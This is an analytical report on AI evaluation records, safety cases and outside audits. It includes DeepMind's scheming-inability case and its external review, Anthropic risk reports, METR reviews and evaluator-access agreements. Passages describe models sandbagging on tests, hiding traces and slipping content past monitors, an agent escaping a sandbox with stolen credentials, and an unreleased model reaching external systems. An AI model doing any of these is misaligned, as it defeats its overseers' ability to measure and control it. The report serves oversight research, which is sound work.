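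Kaur checked nine public documents on leading models for the two numbers needed to calculate a harm rate, an exact count of failures and an exact count of trials. Only one endpoint, or measured outcome, had both. None of the documents reported how strongly the trials depended on one another. Kaur calls this review preliminary and is developing the full audit separately. The review's test is strict, because a reader can sometimes calculate the number of failures from a percentage and a total. But if a developer gives neither the count of failures nor a way to calculate it, a reader can't put a bound on the harm rate, however many prompts the developer ran.

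In the largest survey, Ghosh and colleagues applied their software to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results from 30 organisations (the abstract's count; the main text has 101,955 results). In 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one setting needed to rerun the test was missing. The missing settings were usually the maximum reply length and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the survey had results from both the developer and an outsider. The developers' entries contained none of these settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6 per cent of them.

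The survey measures what reached the database, which may be less than what developers published. A temperature setting in the appendix of a PDF counts as missing if nobody copied it into the database. The median benchmark had three of the survey's 28 documentation fields filled, or 10.7 per cent. That figure is low partly because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description for the software to draw on, so the median benchmark had none. No benchmark filled the field on whether anyone still maintains it, which the survey's own format introduced.

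The more important finding for relying parties is that they usually have no independent score to compare with a reported one. Of the pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2 per cent had results from only one party. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, and in 94 of these, about half, the scores differed by more than the survey's threshold of 5 per cent. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the threshold ignores sampling error.

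### The pharmacy's record

Suppose the pharmacy chain still tries to write a record of its clean test, but finds only the tester's log, which gives the date, the model's name, the 520 prompts, one reply to each and the scores. In the table below, "unknown" means a fact exists but nobody recorded it, and "not done" means there is no fact to record. EvalCards enter "N.A" for anything not publicly available, which can hide the difference between an unpublished test and one that nobody ran. Dhar and colleagues also put some scores in the column for alternative prompting because they couldn't establish how the developer had prompted the model, so readers could mistake an unknown prompting method for a known one.

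| Field | Entry for the pharmacy's test | Format with this field |
|---|---|---|
| Tester's expertise, pay and conflicts of interest | Unknown | Audit Cards |
| Date of test | 2 March | Audit Cards |
| Model | Name known, version unknown | Audit Cards, STREAM |
| System prompt, filters and medicines data | Unknown | Audit Cards, STREAM |
| Language | English only | EvalCards |
| Harm tested | Compliance with harmful requests | Kaur, STREAM |
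| Wrong answers to ordinary questions about doses | Not done | Kaur, STREAM |
| Procedure | Fixed list, one message per prompt, no follow-up | Kaur, Audit Cards |
| Trials and failures | 520 prompts, one reply each, none scored as harmful | Kaur |
| Relation between prompts | Unknown | Kaur |
| Scorer's error rate | Unknown | STREAM |
| Pass mark set before the test | Not done | Kaur, STREAM |
| Same test on a faulty assistant | Not done | Kaur |
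| Comparison with customers' questions | Not done | Kaur |
| Result from a second party | Not done | Evaluation Cards |
| Events that would end the claim | Not done | Audit Cards |

This record supports only the claim that on 2 March, an assistant built on this model replied to 520 harmful requests from a fixed list, and the scorer marked none of the replies as harmful. It does not support calling the assistant "red-teamed and safe". The assistant on the website has changed since 2 March, and the record doesn't contain enough information to determine by how much.

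The bound of 0.57 per cent holds only if the prompts are independent and the scorer misses no harmful replies, and neither condition is known to be met. If the list were 52 requests, each in ten wordings that always succeed or fail together, and the scorer caught only half of all harmful replies, the bound would be about 11 per cent.

The chain can fill in those two fields with little work because it kept the log. Someone can sort the prompts into families in an afternoon. A pharmacist who spends a minute on each of the 520 replies can check every score in less than nine hours, and those checks would replace the unreliable scorer. The model's version and the system prompt are harder to recover because the log doesn't contain them. Copying both into the record on the day of the test would have taken a few minutes.

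Better paperwork can't fix some of the remaining gaps, such as the missing questions about ordinary doses, because they are failures of testing. The record does at least include a line about that gap that a customer can understand.

### Secrecy, routine answers and weak tests

Developers have reasons to leave some fields blank. Later models may learn the answers to published test questions in training, and a detailed question about a pathogen could help an attacker. Reed and colleagues respond to the first concern by arguing that a single sample question reveals very little. The report for Claude Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions as covering knowledge of biological weapons and the steps to make them. Readers couldn't tell from this description whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, but one sample question would have shown them.

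McCaslin and colleagues recommend redacting hazardous details. Their example of a dangerous question hides the pathogen and the laboratory steps but still shows how long and how technical a good answer must be. If even that would reveal too much, the developer can give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report without losing marks under STREAM. The details then form a confidential annex. A hash in the public record could show that nobody has changed the annex since, but the public still has to trust the body that read it.

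Secrecy doesn't explain the largest gaps, however. Audit reports scored worst on access and integrity, yet attackers would gain nothing from learning who paid the auditors, how many days they had or whether the safeguards were on. Contracts may forbid some of these disclosures, but the evaluator can then report that restriction. The pharmacy has even less of an excuse for the unknown entries in its record, since none of them is dangerous.

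Evaluators can also fill in a form by routine. For example, they may write "results may not generalise" under limitations, which is true of any test. Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of the 20 reports acknowledged limitations, but most discussed them in general terms without addressing particular choices of method. Forms also take time, which small evaluators may have to take from testing.

McCaslin and colleagues tried to make it hard to give empty answers. They replaced vague questions, such as whether a report describes how the test was developed, with narrow ones, such as whether it states that someone independently reviewed the answer key. The answer to a narrow question can be false, so a developer takes a risk by inventing one. Anyone with the log can likewise check Kaur's counts. Ghosh and colleagues remove much of the labour by collecting published facts automatically, but software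 can't supply facts that nobody wrote down, and it lets people document a test without thinking about it.

A record can also be complete when the test it describes is poor. McCaslin and colleagues concede that a report can satisfy STREAM even if its evaluations are "highly flawed", and they warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. Audit Cards have the same limit. Staufer and colleagues' survey would have given full marks to a report that openly said nobody had reviewed it and explained why. Even if the pharmacy filled in every unknown entry in its record, the test would still contain no question about an ordinary dose.

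A full record lets other people find weaknesses in an evaluation, but only if someone with the right knowledge reads it. For example, once OpenAI had named the version of the virology test it used, specialists could tell that it was the easier one. Experts told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers mostly read evaluation reports at a high level, because they lack the time and the technical background. The product may also already be on sale by the time someone finds a weakness.

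Reviewing the design before the test runs avoids both problems. Kaur proposes that independent evaluators judge whether the sample size, the coverage and the checks on reworded or new attacks are adequate for the claim the developer intends to make. At the pharmacy, a reviewer with the list of prompts and the planned advertisement would have quickly noticed that the prompts were all harmful requests, while the advertisement was about medicines. The chain could then have changed either before paying for the test. Any disagreement between the reviewer and the chain would also belong in the record. STREAM already has a criterion for notable disagreements about what the results mean, and another for how long people had to interpret them before release.

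## How results become an argument for deployment

A complete record would show the pharmacy chain what its tester did and found. To justify launching the assistant on the basis of that record, the chain must also argue that the findings show the assistant is safe enough for customers, and this argument needs premises that no test result contains. Engineers in several industries write such arguments as safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

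### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

The writer of a safety case starts with a top-level claim, for example that the assistant is safe enough to answer questions about medicines on the chain's website. The writer splits this into narrower claims until a piece of evidence, such as a test result, can support each one directly. For every split, the writer must argue that the narrower claims together establish the broader one, and for every piece of evidence, that it supports the claim above it.

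A defeater is a reason one of these steps may fail. Some defeaters count against the claim, as a customer's report of a dangerous dose would. Others only undermine the evidence for it. For example, if the pharmacists who checked the assistant's drafts skimmed them, their clean result no longer supports the claim, though the assistant may still be safe. The writer can respond to a defeater by providing new evidence, changing the system, narrowing the claim, or stating the remaining doubt and explaining why it is acceptable.

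Suppose the silent trial produced 520 clean drafts, which puts an upper bound of 0.57 per cent on the harm rate. At 1,000 questions a day, that bound allows almost six harmful answers a day. The chain must decide for itself whether that is acceptable, and it sets a limit of one harmful answer in 10,000, which is 57 times stricter than the bound.

An engineer tries to close the gap with a safeguard, a filter that blocks replies with doses above a set threshold. She estimates that it stops 99 per cent of harmful replies, so she multiplies the trial's 0.57 per cent by 1 per cent and gets 0.0057 per cent, well within the limit. But if the filter was on during the trial, the 0.57 per cent already reflects its effect and she has counted it twice. If it was off, she needs evidence for the 99 per cent. Testing the filter on 299 harmful replies and finding that it blocked them all would be enough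 if those replies resembled the assistant's own mistakes, since a filter that checks for high doses won't stop a reply that overlooks a drug interaction.

The case also depends on next month's customers asking similar questions, their follow-up questions being no riskier, and nobody changing the assistant without a retest. It might also include the premise that customers without an assistant would be worse off because they would search the web or guess. That could be a good reason to launch, but the 520 drafts provide no evidence for it.

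An argument for deployment also rests on an assumption about what the score means. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every conversation about suicide. The model would do well on a test that counts refusals, but it would leave people in crisis without help.

### DeepMind's argument about scheming

In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument and examines it step by step.

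DeepMind's first premise was that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows facts about itself and its deployment, can use them, and seeks out more. The second premise was that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. If both premises are true, the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. The argument therefore does not require proof that the model's goals are good, which is harder to test than its stealth.

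| Supporting claim | DeepMind's support | Reviewers' main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm takes top human-level stealth | Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their company | DeepMind gives no worked examples, and an AI can produce more work than people can review |
| Severe harm takes basic situational awareness | Two earlier publications, presented as expert consensus | Neither sets a minimum level, and a prompt can supply knowledge the model lacks |
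| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the stealth | Five tests, with human results for comparison | Only two of the five give much support |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the awareness | Eleven tests | Nine of them test the same ability |

The argument needs only one of the two abilities to be missing, so it can still hold if one set of tests misses an ability the model has. A reader who is 90 per cent sure that the model lacks the stealth and 90 per cent sure that it lacks the awareness should be 99 per cent sure that it lacks at least one, provided that errors in the two judgements are independent. But a model that deliberately underperforms on tests (sandbagging) could hide both abilities, and the combined figure might then be little higher than 90 per cent.

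The first premise has no such backup. A reader who is 70 per cent sure that severe harm requires both abilities gets at most about 70 per cent confidence from the argument, however good the tests are. If that premise is false, the model may still be harmless, but the reader would need other reasons to believe that it is.

### What the reviewers did

Six people each spent about a day a week for three months on the review. They had expertise in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, though some had never worked on a safety case before. Each read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down doubts before the group discussed it, to avoid adopting a colleague's view. They then checked the scope and logic, modelled the system, worked out how it might cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three opposing arguments. They aimed to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the confirmation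 bias of people defending their own case.

The reviewers first had trouble establishing what DeepMind had claimed. The top-level claim was that "AI model X in deployment Y" could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, but the paper never defined severe harm. Elsewhere, DeepMind had described it as harm to humanity on a significant scale and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers defined it themselves as losses of more than $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

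Deployment Y was "internal deployment", which could mean within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. The paper also didn't make clear whether model X included the tools, memory and safeguards around the language model. The reviewers modelled the deployed system themselves, as eleven components, and judged that DeepMind's tests covered only the language model at its centre. This judgement is slightly too harsh, because the reviewers themselves report that in the awareness tests the model worked as an agent on a Linux computer, with access to configuration files and sometimes its own code.

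DeepMind expected the case to hold for "immediate successors" within four months, but named no measurable change that would end it sooner. Barrett and colleagues consider this a fundamental weakness, because the argument relies on the model lacking certain abilities, and developers are working to improve some of them. Planning, for example, makes a model a better assistant but also helps it deceive its overseers.

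Most of these problems were apparent on the first reading once the team pooled its notes, and the more experienced members spotted more of them. The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing information. A short check by experienced readers may therefore provide much of the value of a three-month review, especially when a developer is in a hurry to release.

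### Whether severe harm needs great stealth

The reviewers tested the first premise by looking for severe harm caused without much stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

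CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to DeepMind's supporting claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Knight Capital is a weaker one because its loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold. Both were accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument concerned a model that intends harm. They are still relevant if a scheming model could deliberately make the same kind of change and pass it off as routine work. It would then need only enough stealth to pass one ordinary review, far less than DeepMind assumed. A closer parallel, mentioned in the reviewers' appendix, is the French bank Société Générale, where a trader hid positions that cost the bank billions of euros.

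The reviewers also described routes to harm that require neither stealth nor situational awareness, though both would help. In one, a safety researcher tests an agent in a sandbox but gives it a powerful account and unrestricted internet access. The agent, which needs skill in cybersecurity and long-term planning, finds credentials, sends them outside and sets up a base there. The headline claim covers all severe harm, so it includes this case even if DeepMind doesn't count it as scheming. The reviewers understood from DeepMind that the broad wording was intentional, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

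That assumption makes human oversight essential to the case, yet DeepMind did not describe who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut it down. It did list several relevant defeaters, including that companies may have economic reasons to supervise an AI less closely than an employee.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that DeepMind show the model lacks both abilities, since either alone might be enough for severe harm. A model with stealth but no awareness could get the necessary facts from its prompt, and one with awareness but no stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. Requiring both would remove the argument's backup, because a failure of either set of tests would then defeat it.

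### How much the tests support

In nine of the eleven awareness tests, the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. The reviewers therefore count about three distinct tests. Suppose a model with basic awareness would still fail each kind of task half the time. Its chance of failing every test would be one in 2,048 if all eleven were independent, but one in eight if there were only three distinct kinds.

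A model could also fail these tasks because it lacks persistence or skill with tools. Most of the tests took place in a single session, so they would miss awareness that a model builds up from stored notes over many sessions.

The most informative of the five stealth tests required the model to remove traces of its actions and to get prohibited content past a monitor. Its poor results on these support DeepMind's conclusion. A long strategy task is weaker evidence, because a model could be good at stealth and still fail it by planning badly. In another test, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection, which the reviewers count as weak evidence against the conclusion.

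The reviewers considered giving each claim a likelihood ratio like Kaur's, but they found the numbers this required too subjective to publish and used verbal grades instead. They judged the results to be moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro performs poorly on these tasks, and weak confirmation that it lacks the abilities that would matter in deployment. They also objected that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, which evaluation awareness would make easier.

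The reviewers nevertheless praise DeepMind for a clear argument, thoughtful tests that others can run, and unusual openness about what could defeat the argument. They regard the gaps as typical of the field. DeepMind clarified the intent of the top-level claim before the review began and could comment on a draft, but the published review includes no response from the company.

Some of the criticism depends on what the safety case was for. The reviewers held it to the standard of a high-stakes deployment decision, which requires a finished case to have no unanswered defeaters. But they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for such a decision or meant it as research. As research it contributed a great deal, including the material the reviewers used to criticize it. However, the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card cites it, so a reader could easily take it as part of the case for deployment.

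### Conclusions by comparison

Anthropic often argues for deploying a new model by comparing it with an earlier one. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, and that catastrophic risks from deploying it "remain low given our current mitigations". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 similarly describes the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and reports no new concerning alignment properties.

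The evidence for the Opus 5 conclusion is the two models' test results. Anthropic then has to judge that the assessment of Fable 5 was right, that a model with no greater overall capability is no better at anything dangerous, and that its tests would have revealed a new alignment problem. The second judgement is the easiest to get wrong, because a model can be weaker on average and still be better at one harmful task. Comparing models avoids a lot of repeated work, but any mistake in the original assessment carries over. According to Ryan, Anthropic has acknowledged the more general difficulty that "safer than its predecessor" means a better score on tests that someone built.

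In August 2026 Anthropic raised its overall rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its assessment with eight numbered claims. Like DeepMind, Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, but it also argues that they are unlikely to have certain kinds of misalignment and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Claim 7 is that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient. Barrett and colleagues found no comparable argument for completeness in DeepMind's case.

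Claim 3 combines evidence and judgement. The claim is that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and which Anthropic doesn't know about, is "very unlikely". The four supporting claims are that it is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the way Anthropic trained these models, and an alignment assessment of the models themselves.

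Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose, for illustration, that each reason alone would cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a third of their previous value. Starting from even odds, four independent reasons would bring the probability down to about 1 per cent. If all four depended on the same ability to detect concealed misalignment, they might count for little more than one, and the probability would stay near 25 per cent. This overlap is a concern because experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed that they were misaligned.

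This claim matters more because Anthropic considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from this kind of misalignment. The report lists as limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch errors of reasoning but can't be independent evidence on whether Claude models would mislead Anthropic.

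### Arguments for continuing a training run

A model can do harm before its developer decides whether to deploy it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber testing. In April, DeepMind's reviewers had described a similar route through a badly configured sandbox.

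A safety case for continuing a training run has to rest mainly on containment, because the finished model doesn't exist yet and can't be tested. The developer has to argue that the sandbox will hold, that monitors will notice an attempt to get out, and that someone will then stop the run. Having people and existing models attack these controls provides evidence of how well they work, but the developer has to judge how much more capable the model will become during the run. That judgement is easier if the developer tests the model at intervals and lets the safety case expire at each one, so that it never has to cover more than a small increase in capability.

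According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research staff later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and found more. A developer can fix known vulnerabilities, but a safety case that relies on monitoring also needs an estimate of how many attempts the monitors still miss.

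### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's written risk arguments since October 2025. For the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted text and agreed with Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic later made the same claim for Claude Opus 4.6, excluding cases in which people's harmful intentions play a central role. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted further analysis in places.

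METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 argument that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research and development was very low. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that claim. METR published both an original and an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public text, and the objection remained in the updated version (METR, 2026).

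A reviewer can reject an argument and still believe its conclusion. The reviewer's opinion may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the current model is dangerous. But a regulator who expects the developer to assess its next model by the same reasoning needs the argument itself to be sound, since a bad argument may be right about the current model only by luck.

METR's two reviews of the August report also assess its conclusion separately from its reasoning. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could therefore judge whether the evidence Anthropic described supported its claims, but not whether Anthropic had described that evidence correctly. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*,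 thezvi summarizes the review as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

METR had much more information for its November review, which covered automated research and development. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for such automation. The two findings are compatible because a developer sets an early warning threshold below the level it considers dangerous.

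METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models helps explain the word "plausible". thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR put the pace at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Six weeks earlier, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. Chan and Huamani add that METR's staff disagreed on some points, and that the faster pace may apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Deciding that Anthropic had crossed the threshold therefore meant judging how far progress on such tasks carries over to messier research.

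Readers can't check all of METR's reasoning either. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. According to thezvi, these included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. Readers can compare the estimated pace with public benchmark results, but they have to trust METR on what the redacted findings imply about the risk.

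## Who vouches, and with what access

Anyone who can't see the evidence behind METR's conclusions has to decide how far to trust METR, and the same goes for any other party that vouches for a system. How much trust the party deserves depends on what it stands to gain and how much the developer let it see.

The company that supplies the pharmacy's language model is the first party when it vouches for that model. If the pharmacy chain, as the customer, tests the model before buying it, conformity assessors call this a second-party assessment. A buyer has good reason to look for faults, but it usually sees no more of the model than other customers do and rarely publishes what it finds. Once the chain advertises its own assistant, the chain becomes the first party to the assistant's users. A testing laboratory with no stake in the sale could act as a third party, though its independence helps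 only if it can see enough to catch a mistake.

### What accountants promise

Accountants vouch for other organisations' statements under international standards that set how much assurance each kind of report may give. Suppose the pharmacy chain hires an accounting firm, with pharmacists on the team, to report on its clean test.

| Engagement | What the firm does | What it could report |
|---|---|---|
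| Agreed-upon procedures | Carries out the exact steps agreed with the client | It sent these 520 prompts, and its pharmacists judged none of the replies harmful |
| Limited assurance | Makes enquiries and runs some checks | Nothing came to its attention to suggest that the harm rate exceeded 1 per cent |
| Reasonable assurance | Gathers enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely | In its opinion, the harm rate on prompts of this kind was below 1 per cent |

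A report on agreed-upon procedures gives findings but no conclusion, so readers have to judge what the findings mean. Much AI testing is of this kind, though it may be advertised as more. Limited assurance is worded negatively, so its value, like that of a clean red-team result, depends on how hard the firm looked. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence, but it doesn't correspond to a fixed percentage and isn't a 95 per cent bound.

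For either kind of assurance, the firm needs criteria to measure against, such as a limit of 1 per cent harmful replies, as judged by a pharmacist. "Safe" is too vague to measure, so the firm would have to turn down the chain's advertised claim until someone rewrote it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that such criteria exist yet for the most serious risks. She says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and that companies seldom make structured claims that someone could verify or falsify. She therefore worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. She wants the evidence to be public because people need to inspect judgements before they can develop standards from them.

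### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

An outside audit can provide strong assurance without testing how an AI system behaves. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its work on AI. Before certifying a company, an outside body checks that the company assesses the risks and impacts of its AI systems, chooses controls, keeps records, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The auditors interview staff and read a sample of the records. They don't have to prompt the model, and the standard sets no maximum harm rate.

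The pharmacy's supplier could therefore hold a valid certificate while its model recommended dangerous doses, as long as it followed its procedures for finding and handling such faults. A certificate also has a stated scope, which may not include the product a customer is buying. Certificates normally last three years, with yearly checks. A supplier can update its model every two weeks and keep the certificate, because the certificate doesn't cover the model's weights.

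The certificate supports a claim about how the company works. A certified company is more likely to have recorded the model version and system prompt, which were missing from the pharmacy's log. Those records would make its test results easier to use, but the company would still need the results themselves.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor who reads a sample of records usually assumes that they are genuine. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, wanted a scale that accounts for how much an audit depends on such assumptions. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) with a framework, written with 47 co-authors, that defines four AI Assurance Levels (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026).

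At level 1, auditors examine a system for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At levels 2 and 3, they get progressively more access and time, and take less on trust. At level 4, auditing is continuous and designed to withstand deliberate deception, so that its findings might satisfy even governments that distrust each other. The framework recommends level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The methods needed for the highest levels aren't ready.

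In the pharmacy's case, a level 1 audit could support the claim that the model its supplier provided in March stayed below a stated limit in certain tests. It couldn't rule out that the supplier had run the tests three times and shown the auditors the best run, or had given them a more careful model than the one it sells. To detect either, auditors would need the supplier's logs, time to compare them with what staff remember and, if the supplier were determined to deceive them, a way to verify the logs. Deeper audits can also support claims about the supplier as a whole, including how it uses models internally, its security and how its managers decide what to release.

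Suppose a shallow audit would find a hidden failure 20 per cent of the time and a deep one 90 per cent of the time, and that neither raises false alarms. If a reader initially puts the chance of a hidden failure at 50 per cent, a favourable report from the shallow audit lowers it to 44 per cent, while one from the deep audit lowers it to 9 per cent. Both reports might use the same words, so a relying party needs to know the depth of the audit as well as its conclusion.

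### The developers' account of outside assessment

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are leading AI developers, divides outside assessments into three types by purpose. In confirmation, assessors check the developer's own work by rerunning tests, reviewing their design or examining how the developer reasons from the results to a conclusion. In robustness assessments, they choose their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. In supplementation, they provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

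Supplementation does not put an outsider in a position to vouch for the results. A biologist who writes test questions for a developer may greatly improve the test but have no say in what the results mean. Someone who finds the biologist's name in a system card could easily assume that the biologist helped interpret the results. The Forum also allows open-ended assessments by the developer's own employees if they are sufficiently independent of the team that did the original testing. That may be good practice, but in conformity assessment it counts as first-party work.

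The report describes what each method misses. Reviewing a test's design can't reveal errors made while running it, and reviewing documents shows how safeguards are meant to work, which may differ from how they actually work. Rerunning a test may require a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts, which assessors often can't get. The Frontier Model Forum suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, which is a sensible use of limited time.

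The Forum and AVERI differ most on access. The Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary, while AVERI holds that credible audits depend on deep access. These positions conflict when an assessor is looking for something the developer has overlooked, because the assessor can't know in advance what information they will need, and the developer usually decides what counts as necessary. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is closer to the Forum's position, defining third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's safety capabilities and safeguards.

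### METR inside Anthropic

At least one company gave evaluators much deeper access in late 2026. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to see the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

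According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that, outside those categories, Anthropic staff may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk.

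Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what was removed. METR is the only evaluator to have reached the top of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without approval. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where an evaluator carries out a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

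Requiring the company's approval to publish causes the most trouble when no report appears, since readers can't tell whether a finding was suppressed or the work is unfinished. It also makes a count of favourable reports misleading, because unfavourable ones may be missing, and it gives the company influence over the wording of published reports.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after the announcement, was subject to different terms. It discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

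Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the speedup could show others how to go faster. He added that this assessment was separate from the embedded arrangement and had begun well before it.

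McCandlish's reason is plausible, but it would apply to much of the best evidence about acceleration, since competitors who see proof that a method speeds up research would know to try it. The loss matters because much of the redacted evidence, METR says, had several plausible interpretations, so other researchers might have read it differently. The narrower categories in the embedded arrangement may leave more evidence unredacted, depending on how broadly Anthropic applies the category for commercially sensitive information.

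Some security specialists doubted that the team was large enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, argued that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. A small team can still detect common problems by sampling. If METR read 299 incident records chosen at random and found none with a given fault, it could be 95 per cent confident that less than about 1 per cent of all the records had it, however many there were. But if only one record among 100,000 had the fault, reading 299 would give METR a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it. To find something that rare, the team would probably need an employee to tell it where to look.

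### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised outside evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include model checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), source code, training data and monitoring systems.

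Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions, which Apollo calls subversion. The first of two reports will cover whether training rewarded subversion. The second will cover Apollo's other three claims, on strong tests, internal use and detectable reasoning.

Under the terms Zvi quotes, OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo itself. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) lists security, intellectual property and technical difficulty as permitted grounds for withholding, and reports that Apollo's access is limited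 to models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI.

These limits restrict what Apollo can certify. The claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use covers every model and the whole period of use, but if Apollo finds no attempts in the records it receives, it can vouch only for those records. Its reports are supposed to list the questions it couldn't assess, and that list is a good place for a careful reader to start.

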